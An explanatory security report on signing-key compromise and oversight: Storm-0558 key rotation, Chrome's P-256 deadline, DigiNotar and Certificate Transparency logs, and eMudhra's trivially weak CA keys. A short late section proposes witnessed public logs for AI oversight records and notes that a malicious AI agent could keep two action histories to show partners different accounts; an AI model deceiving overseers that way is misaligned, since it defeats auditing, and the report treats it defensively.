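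Relying parties usually have to accept the old key for a while, because honest users still hold tokens signed with it. If this grace period lasts G days, a thief who copied the key while it was in service gets T/2 + G days of use on average. A grace period of a day or two makes little difference, but a long one cancels most of the benefit of frequent rotation. If relying parties never reject old keys, a stolen key works forever. Frequent rotation can then do harm, because after a year of monthly replacements relying parties accept a dozen old keys as well as the current one, and a thief could use any of them.

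If the thief stays inside the authority's systems for A days and copies each new key as it appears, the average becomes A + T/2, because the last stolen key keeps working after the authority has removed the thief.

| Situation | Average use | Key replaced every 30 days | Key replaced every 365 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| One theft, old keys refused at once | T/2 | 15 days | 183 days |
| One theft, old keys accepted for two more years | T/2 + 730 | 745 days | 913 days |
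| Thief keeps access for 100 days, old keys refused at once | 100 + T/2 | 115 days | 283 days |
| Old keys never refused | No limit | No limit | No limit |

Moving from yearly to monthly rotation shortens the time a thief can use a stolen key by 92% in the first row but by only 18% in the second. An authority that is slow to refuse old keys therefore gets little benefit from the extra work of rotating them often.

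Microsoft's case was close to the last row. The 2016 key was due to be retired in March 2021, but the mail servers accepted it until June 2023. Microsoft suspects that Storm-0558 obtained it during an intrusion into the corporate network between April and August 2021. If so, retiring the key on schedule would have made it useless before it was stolen. Late retirement also lets a thief exploit mistakes that the authority makes after the theft. The stolen consumer key became more useful in 2022, when the business mail system mistakenly began to accept consumer keys.

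The Board suggests rotating keys automatically about once a month. This would have hindered the group by forcing it to steal a new key for each operation, but it would not have kept out a group that was ready to use the key immediately. According to the State Department's first report to the FBI, the intruders were in its mailboxes from 13 to 20 June, so a monthly key with half its life left would have lasted long enough.

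### What other providers did, and what Microsoft has changed

Stateful tokens are probably the most useful measure in the Board's report for stopping a thief who uses a stolen key quickly. Google records its tokens in a database as it issues them and, wherever possible, checks each token it receives against that record. Because this check doesn't depend on signatures, Google can refuse a token forged with a stolen key, which has a valid signature but no entry in the database. Other companies' services that accept the same tokens can't make this check because they don't have access to the database.

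The Board also recommends separate keys for separate customers, which would limit the access any one stolen key gives. It advises companies to use a single library for checking tokens, because Microsoft's use of several had made the validation error easier to make and harder to fix. Each measure it recommends was already in use at one or more of the large cloud companies.

Microsoft fixed the validation error and replaced its other signing keys by early July 2023. In September 2024 it announced that it now generated, stored and automatically rotated the signing keys of both identity services in hardware security modules, as TechTarget's *Microsoft issues first Secure Future Initiative report* describes. Microsoft's April 2025 progress report, *Securing our future*, repeats this. By then Microsoft had also moved the consumer signing service into confidential virtual machines, which encrypt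 their memory so that other software on the same hardware cannot read it.

These changes fit the suspected theft well. An HSM keeps the key out of the server's ordinary memory, so a crash snapshot of that server should not contain it. Automatic rotation removes the manual step that contributed to the outage. But Charlie Bell, then Microsoft's head of security, said only that the changes help against the routes "that we suspect the actor used", as quoted in The Hacker News' *Microsoft Secures MSA Signing* (2025). Microsoft never established how the key got out, so it can't show that it has closed the route the thieves took.

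Microsoft reports that, as of November 2025, about 95% of the machines that sign for Entra ID used confidential computing, and standard libraries checked more than 94% of Entra ID tokens within Microsoft. It had also introduced stateful checks with "high coverage for critical tokens" and split many types of key into narrower ones. The remaining few per cent may matter more than their size suggests, because the 2023 intruders needed only one old key and one mail system with an incomplete check.

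Microsoft's latest report, *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026), is less specific about signing keys. It states that three objectives have reached their target and three are nearly complete, but its summary does not name them. Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026), which covers the same period, puts the isolation of credentials between separate environments at 98.7%. Microsoft reported all these figures itself. The Board had wanted CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, to check the large providers' practices every year and publish the results.

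### Forced replacement: Chrome's deadline for P-256 keys

Replacing a key with another of the same type does not help if the weakness is in the mathematics behind that type. Such a weakness could let an attacker calculate the private key from the public one without breaking into anything, so an HSM would offer no protection. The authority then has to change to a different type of key, and its relying parties have to stop accepting the old type.

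Google's Chrome security team announced a change of this kind for the web on 3 December 2026. *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) states that from 15 March 2027 Chrome intends to stop trusting CA keys that use P-256, one of the most common types of signing key. P-256 is an elliptic curve, a mathematical structure from which software derives matching private and public keys. Visitors to a website whose certificate depends on a P-256 CA key will see a full-page warning. The team gives "increased urgency" as its reason for moving faster and does not describe any weakness in P-256.

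In *Why your CA is about to have a busy December*, Hurst (2026) counted 340 affected CA certificates, belonging to eight of the 43 organisations that Chrome trusts as CAs. About 23% of unexpired web certificates depend on them by Hurst's count, and about 25% by Chrome's. Nearly all of these web certificates will expire before the March deadline anyway, and most site owners will get a suitable replacement at their next renewal without noticing. Chrome's test applies only to the CA keys above a website's certificate, so a site may keep its own P-256 key for now, though Google advises against it.

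A few CAs have most of the work to do. Google Trust Services accounts for about 15 of the 23 percentage points, and it has no intermediate CA on a larger curve that could take over. Hurst, who founded Google Trust Services, explains that it chose P-256 because web pages loaded faster with it than with the larger curve P-384. P-384 seemed to offer no extra safety, since experts expected a quantum computer to break both curves at about the same time.

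Under Chrome's rule, the relying party will refuse the old keys on a fixed date whether or not the CA is ready. Microsoft's rotation had no such deadline, and the company could postpone retiring its 2016 key indefinitely because its mail servers accepted whatever keys it published. A CA that misses Chrome's deadline will lose customers, so it has a strong reason to finish on time. To keep services available, Google has given 102 days' notice and relies on ordinary expiry for most of the replacement.

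### What the AI companies found, and what others infer about P-256

The day before Google's announcement, three US government bodies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), issued an unusual warning that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptographic systems now in use. The discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat". The NSA also told operators of the most sensitive government systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. In its guidance, the NSA lists several older methods to remove, none of which had ever been approved for those systems. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, note that the agency does not say there that anyone has broken these methods.

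On 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed part of the story in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026). They wrote that each company, while testing models it had not yet released, had independently discovered that some cryptographic methods used to secure the internet are weaker than expected. The problem lies in the mathematics of these methods, and NIST's new post-quantum standards do not share it. The companies see no immediate threat to the public. The statement does not name the affected methods. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that the companies will not publish how they found the flaws, so outside experts cannot yet judge their severity.

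People have confused these weaknesses with a theoretical attack on lattice cryptography, the basis of several post-quantum methods, that Anthropic published the same week, on 30 November. The joint statement says that the two findings are unrelated. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that independent cryptographers considered the attack impractical.

Neither Google nor the AI companies have said that P-256 is one of the weakened systems, but others have inferred it. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains the cryptography libraries of the programming language Go, read the NSA's list as a warning about 256-bit elliptic curves, and Hurst thinks Chrome's rule supports this reading. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, refers to a significant advance against at least one widely used public-key system, achieved without a quantum computer. The security writer Bruce Schneier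 heard from "a reliable source" that P-256 was broken. He added that he did not know the details, and that cryptographers call a system broken when it is weaker than designed, even if nobody can exploit the weakness in practice.

Martin (2026), in *Chrome to ditch widely used cryptography as rumors of 'break' circulate*, offers a more mundane explanation, that Google may simply be following the NSA. The replacement certificates Google recommends meet an older NSA standard that has never permitted P-256. The cryptographer Adam Back made a similar objection to Schneier's post, noting that the NSA has left P-256 off its approved list since 2015.

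The NSA's list could explain why Google singled out P-256, but not the hurry, because the list has excluded the curve for eleven years. Fear of quantum computers does not explain the choice well, since Chrome will still accept P-384. Google has also given the largest share of the work to its own CA, at a time of year when many companies avoid changing their systems. A newly found weakness in P-256 therefore seems more likely, but as of 6 December this was an inference, and no public evidence showed that anyone could forge a P-256 signature.

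The findings have already brought other deadlines forward. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to finish moving their systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than before. Google set a 2029 deadline in March, and in July Microsoft was still aiming for the same year for its critical products, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *Chrome’s March 2027 certificate change puts some website operators on a deadline*.

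Chrome's rule applies only to CAs that the public web relies on. A company that runs a private CA, for example to issue credentials to its own AI agents, can keep using P-256 after March. Its relying parties will accept the old keys until the company decides to refuse them.

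## DigiNotar and the public logs that followed: making misuse of an authority visible

In July 2011 an intruder used the systems of DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, to issue at least 531 false certificates. DigiNotar discovered the break-in on 19 July, but in August attackers used one of the certificates, issued for Google's websites, to intercept the traffic of people in Iran. The public learned of the break-in on 28 August, from a Gmail user. After the attack, Google engineers designed Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs in which anyone can look up the certificates that certificate authorities have issued.

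### The break-in

DigiNotar began in 1998 as a collaboration between notaries. Its certificates secured websites, gave electronic signatures the legal force of handwritten ones and protected Dutch government services such as vehicle registration. Browsers trusted its root key, so DigiNotar could vouch for any website, including those of companies that had never been its customers.

Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues (2012) give the fullest account in *Black Tulip*. They worked for Fox-IT, the security company that investigated for DigiNotar and then for the Dutch government. DigiNotar's physical security was impressive. The CA servers stood in a room behind a hand scanner, a PIN pad and interlocking doors. Two employees had to approve each certificate request. The signing keys were in hardware security modules, and an employee had to activate them with a smartcard and a PIN.

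The intruder broke in over the network, taking over two web servers on 17 June. They then moved through the office systems, reached the CA servers on 1 July and issued the first false certificate on 10 July. They eventually compromised all eight CA servers.

The intruder could use a server's signing keys without copying them by controlling the server, because DigiNotar's software automatically signed any request that reached it while the key was active. On six of the eight servers, the software was also signing routine lists of revoked certificates, which required an active key, so staff had apparently left those keys switched on. The two-person check didn't prevent this because it took place in the office, before a request reached the signing software.

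The false certificates carried 53 different names, including those of Google, Skype, Microsoft's update service, the CIA and the British intelligence service MI6. Another 187 of the 531 imitated certificates of CAs. The Fox-IT list contains only 46 domain names, many of them repeated, although *Operation Black Tulip*, an early analysis by the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, refers to hundreds of websites.

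### Forty days of silence

On 19 July DigiNotar repaired a broken daily test that compared the certificates it had issued with its customer records. The test at once revealed certificates that no customer had ordered. DigiNotar revoked the ones it could find and hired a security firm, and by the end of July its staff thought they had contained the incident. ENISA points out that the company did not immediately tell its customers or the authorities.

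DigiNotar had missed the Google certificate, whose serial number survived only in a deleted database file. From 4 August, large numbers of Iranians who tried to reach Google landed on fake servers, probably because the attackers had fed false addresses to the systems that look up website names. The servers presented the false certificate, and most browsers accepted it.

Many browsers also checked with DigiNotar whether the certificate was still valid. DigiNotar's server returned "good" for any serial number that had not been revoked, including numbers it had no record of, as the technical standard prescribed. It did so 654,313 times for the false Google certificate, to 298,140 internet addresses. About 95% of the requests came from Iran, and most of the others came through services that hide a user's location. The number of victims is uncertain, because several people can share an address,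 one person can use several, and some old browsers never checked. The attackers could have read the victims' email, collected their passwords and used their Gmail accounts to reset passwords elsewhere.

DigiNotar's server logged all these requests. Hoogstraaten and colleagues recommend that CAs check such logs for serial numbers they don't recognise. Doing so would probably have exposed this attack within days.

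Chrome exposed it instead, because Google had built into the browser an extra check on certificates for its own sites. On 28 August, a user in Iran asked on a Google support forum why Chrome was warning him about Gmail. DigiNotar revoked the certificate the next day. The Dutch government withdrew its trust in the company on 3 September, and most browser makers that still trusted it followed. A court declared DigiNotar bankrupt on 20 September.

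### Logs that could not clear the innocent certificates

DigiNotar might have kept some of its business if it could have shown which certificates were genuine. But it stored its logs on the CA servers, where the intruder had full administrator rights. One server recorded nothing for about eight hours on 2 July. Another server's log has a gap of six and a half hours, beginning on the night the intruder issued that server's first 198 false certificates. Somebody had also deleted database records. The investigators never found the certificates behind 198 of the 531 log entries, and they found 236 serial numbers that matched no certificate.

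The investigators concluded that a suspicious log entry was only a hint of misuse and that the absence of one did not rule it out. Nobody could therefore trust any certificate from the affected CAs, and DigiNotar had to revoke almost all of them, including those Dutch ministries were using.

DigiNotar's software signed blocks of each log file so that staff could detect changes. Two files failed this check and the rest passed. The investigators did not establish whether the software would detect the deletion of a whole file.

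### A certificate counts only if it is public

Under Certificate Transparency, browsers refuse a certificate unless its issuer has sent it to public logs. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *RFC 9162*, describe version 2.0 of the system, which is still experimental, but the basic procedure is the same in the logs that browsers use today:

1. Before it issues a certificate, the CA sends a preliminary version to several logs.
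2. Each log returns a signed timestamp, which commits the log's operator to listing the certificate.
3. The CA puts the timestamps into the finished certificate.
4. The browser checks the timestamps when a user visits the website.
5. The website's owner reads the new entries in the logs and looks for certificates that nobody ordered.

Chrome has applied this rule to every publicly trusted certificate issued since the end of April 2018, according to Google Chrome's *Certificate Transparency*. Under Chrome's policy, a certificate with embedded timestamps needs two if it lasts up to 180 days and three if it lasts longer, and the timestamps must come from at least two operators.

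If an intruder in DigiNotar's systems issued a false Google certificate today, Chrome would reject it unless it was in the public logs, where Google could find it. DigiNotar's daily test served the same purpose as Google's search would, but DigiNotar could break the test by accident and keep the results private.

### From a chain of hashes to a tree

The public logs need a better structure than DigiNotar's had, because their operators might be dishonest or hacked too. The simplest kind of tamper-evident log is a hash chain. Each new hash covers the new entry and the hash before it:

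hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁ ‖ entryₙ),

where H is the hash function and ‖ means "followed by". Anyone who changes entry 3 in a log of 1,000 entries also changes every hash from the third to the last. The operator signs the latest hash, and that one signature covers the whole history.

Anyone who controls both the log and its signing key can rewrite everything. In a log of 1,000 entries, they could change entry 3, recompute the 998 hashes from there to the end in a fraction of a second and sign the new final hash. Only an outsider who had kept an earlier hash could notice. To compare it with the new log, the outsider would have to recompute every hash in between, which for a log of a billion entries could mean downloading 32 gigabytes of hashes.

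Crosby and Wallach, in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, therefore started from a logger that nobody trusts. Auditors challenge it to prove that a given entry is still there and that today's log is consistent with what they saw before. To make these proofs short, they arranged the hashes in a tree. Certificate Transparency uses essentially the same structure, called a Merkle tree. With eight entries it looks like this:

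```
                    root
             /                \
        H1234                  H5678
       /     \                /     \
    H12       H34          H56       H78
   /   \     /   \        /   \     /   \
  H1   H2   H3   H4      H5   H6   H7   H8
```

H1 to H8 are the hashes of the eight entries. Each hash above them is computed from the two below it, so H12 is the hash of H1 and H2 together. The operator signs only the root.

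Suppose a browser has the certificate in entry 3 and wants to know whether it is really in the log. The log sends three hashes: H4, H12 and H5678. The browser hashes the certificate to get H3, combines H3 with H4 to get H34, combines H12 with H34 to get H1234, and combines H1234 with H5678. If the result equals the signed root, the certificate is in the tree. The operator can't fake this for a missing certificate without finding two different inputs that have the same hash, which is infeasible. (Laurie and colleagues add a 0 byte before hashing an entry and a 1 byte before hashing a pair, so that nobody can pass off a hash from the middle of the tree as an entry.)

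A consistency proof shows that entries have been added to a log without changing or removing earlier ones. Suppose an auditor saved the root when the log had six entries, and that root was the hash of H1234 and H56. The log now has eight entries, and it sends the auditor H1234, H56 and H78. The auditor combines H1234 with H56 and checks that the result matches the old root. They then combine H56 with H78, combine H1234 with that result, and check that this matches the new root. Both calculations used the same H1234 and H56, so the first six entries are unchanged.

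These proofs stay short as the log grows, because doubling the number of entries adds only one level to the tree. Proving that an entry is in a log of a billion takes log₂(1,000,000,000) ≈ 30 hashes, or 960 bytes at 32 bytes each. A consistency proof needs at most one more hash.

### When a log's own key was exposed

In practice, browsers accept the log's signed timestamp and open the page without waiting for an inclusion proof. Somebody may check later that the certificate was added to the log. The log is therefore an authorisation authority too, and anyone who stole its key could sign timestamps for certificates that never appear in it.

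In May 2020, an attacker may have stolen the signing key of CT2, a log run by the CA DigiCert. The attacker used a recently disclosed flaw in Salt, a program that manages servers, to get into the system that controlled the log's machines. Rowley (2020), in *CT2 Log Compromised via Salt Vulnerability*, reported for DigiCert that the attacker could have fetched the key. He doubted that they had, because they were openly running other services on the machines and did not seem to know what they had found. But DigiCert could not rule it out, so it treated the key as stolen and stopped the log from accepting new entries. DigiCert's other logs ran on separate systems and were unaffected.

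O'Brien (2020), in *Upcoming Retirement of DigiCert Log Server 2*, explained that Chrome treats nearly every log failure as deliberate because it can't tell an honest mistake from misconduct. Chrome's rules already required timestamps from more than one log, so anyone who wanted to hide a false certificate would have needed a CA's signature, the key to DigiCert's CT2 log and the help of another log. Every certificate with a CT2 timestamp also had one from a log in good standing, so Chrome could retire CT2 within three weeks and expect no website to break. Rejecting all of CT2's past timestamps would have disabled millions of certificates.

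Chrome's cut-off date fell about a day after the break-in, and a member of the public asked why it would honour timestamps from that day. O'Brien replied that an earlier date would not have protected users any better. That seems right, since a thief can put any date on a forged timestamp, and only the need for a second log's timestamp protects users. Requiring both timestamps works like multi-party signing, with separate companies holding the keys.

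### Split views, and how witnesses detect them

A dishonest operator can also get around the tree by keeping two versions, one with the false certificate for the intended victims and one without it for the website's owner. Each version has a signed root, and every proof is valid within its own tree. Laurie and colleagues concede that these split views force users to treat each log as a trusted third party.

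If a victim and the owner compared roots, they would catch the operator, because no consistency proof can connect two trees with different histories. But they have no reason to know each other. Valsorda's *Building a Transparent Keyserver* describes a solution used by newer kinds of public log. Independent services called witnesses each store the latest root they saw from a log. When the operator wants to publish a new root, it sends the witnesses a consistency proof, and each witness signs the root if the proof is correct. Users accept only roots with enough of these signatures. A witness needs to store just one root per log, so running one costs very little.

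Users and the people who monitor the log must have at least one honest witness in common. If users require signatures from k of n witnesses and monitors require m, the two groups share at least k + m − n witnesses. In Valsorda's example, users require three out of ten, so monitors need signatures from at least eight, because 3 + 8 − 10 = 1.

His own service, an online directory of encryption keys, accepts a history signed by any two of three witnesses, which are run by a Google team, the VPN company Mullvad and his own firm, Geomys. Any two such pairs again share at least one witness, but that witness could be Geomys, which also runs the log. Geomys could in principle show users a history signed by itself and Google, and show monitors a different one signed by itself and Mullvad. Monitors could rule this out by requiring all three signatures.

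Witnesses check only that a log's past entries have not been changed. Transparency.dev's *Can I Get a Witness Network* gives the example of a log of firmware, the software built into devices. Witnesses can confirm that everyone sees the same list, but they can't tell whether the firmware on it is legitimate.

On the web, Google Chrome tests whether the logs it accepts are append-only and consistent from every point of view, and it has audited timestamps since March 2021 (Ristić, 2022, *Chrome Removes “One Google Log” Requirement from Its CT Policy*). This has worked well enough for Google to stop requiring that every certificate appear in one of its own logs. But Google still does a large share of the checking, and it also runs a CA and the most popular browser.

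### What a public log cannot do

A log doesn't prevent a CA from issuing a false certificate. The certificate works from the moment of issue until somebody notices it and gets it revoked. A public log would have cut short the attack on Iranian users, but an attacker who needs only an hour could finish before anyone reads the new entry.

Somebody also has to read the log. Valsorda compares a log without monitoring to a backup that nobody ever restores. A monitor has to download the web's logs in full to be sure of finding the entries about one site. SSLMate, which monitors the logs for customers, keeps the contents of every log in a 51-terabyte database, according to *CAs Are Issuing Broken Certificates Again*. Most website owners who want to watch the logs will need such a service. They also need an accurate list of the certificates they have ordered, or they won't recognise a false one.

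Finally, the logs protect only relying parties that require certificates to be logged, as Chrome and Apple's systems do. Software that doesn't check for log timestamps will accept an unlogged forgery, as browsers did in 2011. This became a concern again with the eMudhra keys in 2026. Google has narrowed the gap by also setting rules for CAs. DigiCert reports that Chrome required them to log all their website certificates, including test certificates, by 15 June 2026. An unlogged certificate is now a sign that something is wrong, but an intruder who has taken over a CA will not follow the rule.

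### How the logs run today

Five organisations run the logs that hold most of the world's certificates, according to Feisty Duck's *Waiting for Static CT Logs*. It describes constant trouble with databases, storage and overload, and warns that the system may not be ready for wider failures or a deliberate attack. If too few logs are working, CAs can't issue certificates that browsers will accept.

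The operators have responded by moving to "static" logs, which publish the tree as ordinary files that are cheaper to store and serve. *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs* (Aas, 2025) announced that Let's Encrypt, a non-profit CA, would shut down its older logs on 28 February 2026. Let's Encrypt now runs only static logs (Let's Encrypt, *Certificate Transparency (CT) Logs*).

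Chrome was more cautious at first. It required each certificate to have at least one timestamp from an older log, partly because the new logs ran untested software and several might fail at once, a common-cause failure. In November 2025, the Chrome team proposed dropping this requirement (DeBlasio, 2025, *Discussion*). By then Chrome had accepted static logs from three operators, who used two different programs between them. The original worry was reasonable, as IPng's *Certificate Transparency* lists a log that its operator had to retire because of a bug in one of the new programs.

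Valsorda mentions a proposal for a more thorough redesign, called Merkle Tree Certificates, in which each certificate would carry proof that it is in the log and signatures from outside parties who had checked the log. A browser could then verify that a certificate was logged before opening the page, without relying on a log's signed timestamp.

### Public logs for AI oversight

Public logs with outside witnesses do not yet seem common for AI oversight records, such as who approved an agent's action or who overrode a safeguard. The closest established example is Sigstore's public log, which records software signatures. Sigsum, a project that builds witnessed logs, suggests using them to record emergency access to systems and commands typed directly on servers.

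A small project called Tulpa applies the idea to AI agents that deal with one another. Each agent keeps a hash chain of its actions, but a malicious agent could keep two chains and show different histories to different partners, as Tulpa's *Witness Service* explains. Tulpa therefore records the agents' events in a Merkle tree on a separate server, which receives hashes and basic details of each event but no messages. Tulpa runs this server itself, so an agent's partners still have to trust Tulpa unless outside witnesses check the tree.

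Confidentiality is probably the main obstacle for companies, since an oversight record may reveal customers' data or security weaknesses. Valsorda's directory gets around this by publishing scrambled versions of its users' email addresses. Outsiders can't recover the addresses by hashing guesses, but a user can ask the server for the value that identifies their own entries. An AI company could publish its approvals in a similar form and give the full text to an auditor. The auditor could then check that the company had not changed or removed any approval after publishing it, but would need other evidence to find approvals the company never logged.

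## The eMudhra keys of 2026: what a hardware security module does not guarantee

In October 2026 a researcher calculated the private keys of eight certificate authorities (CAs) run by eMudhra, an Indian company, using only their public certificates. One of the keys was the number 4, even though eMudhra had made all eight in hardware security modules (HSMs) during a scripted ceremony. Firefox and Chrome blocked the CAs the same day, but many non-browser programs kept accepting them until somebody updated the software.

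### What an HSM does, and how laboratories certify it

An HSM generates keys from its own source of random numbers and keeps them inside its tamper-resistant case. To sign a certificate, the CA's software sends the HSM a hash of the text and the label of the key to use, and the HSM returns a signature.

The owner can also require several people for sensitive tasks, such as creating or copying a key. Each operator holds a smartcard, and the device starts the task only after enough operators have inserted their cards. Cards like these did little to protect DigiNotar, because its staff had apparently left the keys active.

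Keys sometimes have to leave the HSM, for a backup or for a second data centre. The HSM then "wraps" the key by encrypting it with another key. A second HSM that holds this other key can unwrap it, without exposing the unencrypted key to any person or ordinary computer in between.

Customers can hardly test a sealed device themselves, so they rely on certification. The main standard is FIPS 140-3, from the US government. An accredited laboratory tests a model of HSM, then US and Canadian agencies review the results and certify the model at one of four levels. Public CAs normally need Level 3 or a comparable certificate under Common Criteria, an international scheme. At Level 3, the device must identify each operator and erase its secrets when someone opens the case. The laboratory tests the device and its built-in software, but not the scripts that a customer later writes to operate it.

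A key ceremony covers part of that gap. The operators follow a written script in a secure room, while witnesses or a camera record each step. Afterwards the CA should have evidence that the device generated the key, that nobody made an unauthorised copy, and that the new certificate contains the matching public key. The industry's rules require an auditor's report on the ceremony for a root key and recommend an auditor's presence for most of the keys below it. The ceremonies for the domain name system's root key are the best-known example.

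### Two sets of keys with the same names

On 30 April 2025 eMudhra held a ceremony to generate keys for eight intermediate CAs, which do the everyday signing so that the root key can stay locked away. Six were for website certificates and two for certificates that identify the makers of software. *Quick thoughts about the eMudhra incident* (Hochstein, 2026) quotes the company's later account to Mozilla and Google. According to that account, eMudhra meant to export the keys to data centres in the United States and Europe, for customers whose data had to stay in those regions. It had therefore changed its usual ceremony so that, after generating each key, the script would wrap it, unwrap it and put it back into the HSM as a rehearsal for the export.

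The original keys were sound, but the rehearsal left a second key in the HSM for each CA, and a flaw in the script made that key weak. eMudhra then mistakenly used the weak keys in its requests for the CAs' certificates, and its root signed them. It sent the same requests to Sectigo, another CA, whose root also signed them in May. This practice, called cross-signing, lets software that trusts only Sectigo's root accept eMudhra's certificates too.

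eMudhra called this account preliminary, and its two versions differ in details that matter. In the first, the HSM created the weak keys and their labels were "similar" to those of the good ones. In the second, the script re-imported the weak keys from outside and the labels were identical. Neither explains how a number of about 116 digits became one of three digits or fewer. Bad luck with the random numbers is not a serious possibility, since the chance that a random 384-bit number falls below 256 is 2⁸/2³⁸⁴, or about one in 10¹¹³, and here it would have had to happen eight times.

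Comparing the public keys from before and after the rehearsal would have exposed the fault immediately, because a key that is wrapped and unwrapped correctly keeps the same public key. eMudhra told Google that it did not understand at the time that the two objects contained different data, which suggests that nobody made the comparison.

Hochstein notes the irony that a security requirement (keeping data in its region) and a test helped create the weakness. He concludes that each addition to a system brings new risks, not that either was a bad idea. That is true, but eMudhra could have avoided this particular risk by rehearsing the export beforehand with throwaway keys.

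### Why a private key of 4 is no secret

The keys belong to the elliptic curve P-384. On such a curve the private key is a whole number d, and the public key is the point

Q = d × G,

where G is a fixed point that everybody uses and "× " means adding G to itself d times by the curve's own rules. For d = 4, the public key is G + G + G + G. Software can compute Q quickly even when d is enormous, because it can double its way up (2G, 4G, 8G and so on). Nobody has published a practical way to get back from Q to a large d.

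If d is small, anyone can find it by computing G, 2G, 3G and so on until the result equals the public key in the certificate. Helme (2026), in *Eight Bits of Trust; eMudhra's CA keys cracked in milliseconds*, did this for all eight keys on a laptop in less than a second. The six website keys were 4, 56, 115, 155, 156 and 230, and the two software keys were 66 and 237. Each was a 48-byte number in which 47 bytes were zeros.

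There are better methods than counting. They need a number of steps close to the square root of the number of possible keys, which makes them fast for keys that are merely too small and hopeless for proper ones:

| Private key | Steps needed | Time at a million steps per second |
|---|---|---|
| Below 2⁸, like eMudhra's | At most 255, by counting | Under a millisecond |
| Below 2⁶⁴ | About 2³³ | About 2.4 hours |
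| Random, up to 2³⁸⁴ | About 2¹⁹² | About 2 × 10⁴⁴ years |

Helme points out that 4 × G is a valid point on the curve and that the certificates pass every structural check. A test signature would also have passed, because 4 and 4 × G are a matching key pair. The standard range for a private key starts at 1, so software that checks only the range will accept 4.

These keys were effectively public from the day eMudhra published the certificates, whereas in an ordinary key theft a particular person takes the key at a particular time. There is no way to find out who else might have worked out the eMudhra keys.

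### The warning of May 2025

A CA regularly signs and publishes a revocation list, which names the certificates that relying parties should no longer accept. On 29 May 2025 eMudhra published lists for the six new website CAs, but their signatures could not be verified with the public keys in the CAs' certificates. Sectigo noticed and wrote to eMudhra on 3 June, but an email filter quarantined the message. A second email got through on the evening of 5 June. By 07:30 UTC the next morning eMudhra had published new lists with valid signatures.

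eMudhra's incident report is in Mozilla Bugzilla's *eMudhra* (2025), a page of the public system in which Mozilla tracks CAs' mistakes. The company put the failure down to an error in a manual process. Staff had selected the wrong key, and the second person who should have verified the signatures had not caught it. It promised to automate the process and to test the signature on every new list before publication. It counted itself lucky that the six CAs had not yet issued any certificates. Mozilla asked for final comments and closed the case that summer.

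shenetworks (2026), in *How Does a Private Key End Up Being 4?*, relates what eMudhra says now, which turns the 2025 report upside down. The company had signed the first lists with the strong keys, and the signatures failed because the certificates contained the weak ones. It then signed the lists again with the weak keys, and the test passed. The keys that the report described as incorrect were the good ones.

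When a signature doesn't match a certificate, either the signer used the wrong key or the certificate contains the wrong key. eMudhra considered only the first possibility. It already knew that its systems held a second key for each CA, and asking where that key came from would have led it to examine the ceremony. The promised automatic test could not detect a weak key in a certificate, because it only compares each signature with the certificate, and a list signed with the weak key would match.

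### Sixteen months in plain view

The certificates stayed in public databases for the next 16 months, during which people checked eMudhra's records for other problems. In November 2025, Chrome's staff found that the company had disclosed four earlier CA certificates weeks too late, according to Mozilla Bugzilla. In December, eMudhra checked that the web addresses of the revocation lists for all its root and issuing CAs exactly matched those in a shared database (Mozilla Bugzilla, *eMudhra emSign PKI Services*). It also had a system for refusing customers' keys that were already known to be compromised, but none of these checks tested the strength of eMudhra's own keys.

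In *How I almost found the eMudhra d=4 Private Key*, Hanno (2026) describes nearly finding one of eMudhra's private keys while working on badkeys, a free tool that looks for weak public keys. In November 2025 Theo Buehler suggested that the tool should look for elliptic-curve keys with small private numbers. Hanno had already written a script that generated all such keys up to 16 on the common curves, so the eMudhra key, whose private number is 4, was already on his laptop. He also ran badkeys regularly on every CA certificate in the shared database, so adding the script's output to the tool's blocklist would have exposed the key at the next scan. He held off because he hoped for a more elegant method that would cover far more keys, and then a different weakness took up his time.

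A crude check in November would have been more useful than a thorough one a year later. Arvid Vermote, a member of Mozilla's security forum, asked in October whether other certificate authorities might have the same problem. Hanno writes that many people have searched since then, and that as of 3 December nobody had reported another such key in real use.

### How far the blocks reached

The researcher who found the keys calls himself Wayne. To prove his discovery without publishing the keys, he signed the message "We have a problem here - Wayne" with each of them. *Compromised eMudhra Intermediate Certificates*, Jackson's announcement for Mozilla, states that Mozilla received Wayne's report at 20:06 UTC on Saturday 17 October 2026 and finished blocking the certificates in Firefox at 22:59. Jackson's website about the incident, *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise* (Jackson, 2026), lists when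 other companies acted.

eMudhra and Sectigo revoked the certificates too, but a revocation works only on relying parties that hear about it. Browser makers send their own lists of blocked certificates to every copy of the browser, and Firefox doesn't even need a restart. Most other programs that make secure connections have nothing of the kind. Helme explains that tools such as curl (which fetches web pages and files from the command line), Python and Go normally trust whatever roots are in a file on the computer. By default they don't check for revocation, and they don't require a certificate to be in the public logs.

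| Relying party | How the block reaches it | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Firefox and Chrome | List sent by the browser maker | Blocked on 17 October |
| Apple devices | List sent by Apple | Blocked on 19 October |
| Windows | List sent by Microsoft | Blocked on 20 October |
| Go programs on Linux | New version of Go, then a rebuild of each program | Go fixed on 19 October |
| Python programs that use the certifi root list | New version of certifi | Version dated 19 October |
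| curl as supplied with macOS | New version of a file of roots | File not yet updated on Jackson's site |
| Node.js | New version of Node.js | Pending on Jackson's site |

The entry for curl shows that two programs on the same laptop can treat the certificates differently. macOS had blocked them, but the copy of curl that comes with it reads a separate file and ignores the system's list, so a user could see a warning in Safari and none from curl.

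A plain file of roots also can't express "trust this root, except for these eight CAs". Jackson advised operators who could not block individual CAs to consider removing the roots above them. Mozilla removed eMudhra's root from the list it maintains for other software, and accepted that some legitimate websites would stop working for users of that software. Removing that root leaves the second path, through Sectigo's root, so Jackson's site tests the two separately. Sectigo's root presumably supports many websites unrelated to eMudhra, which makes it harder to remove.

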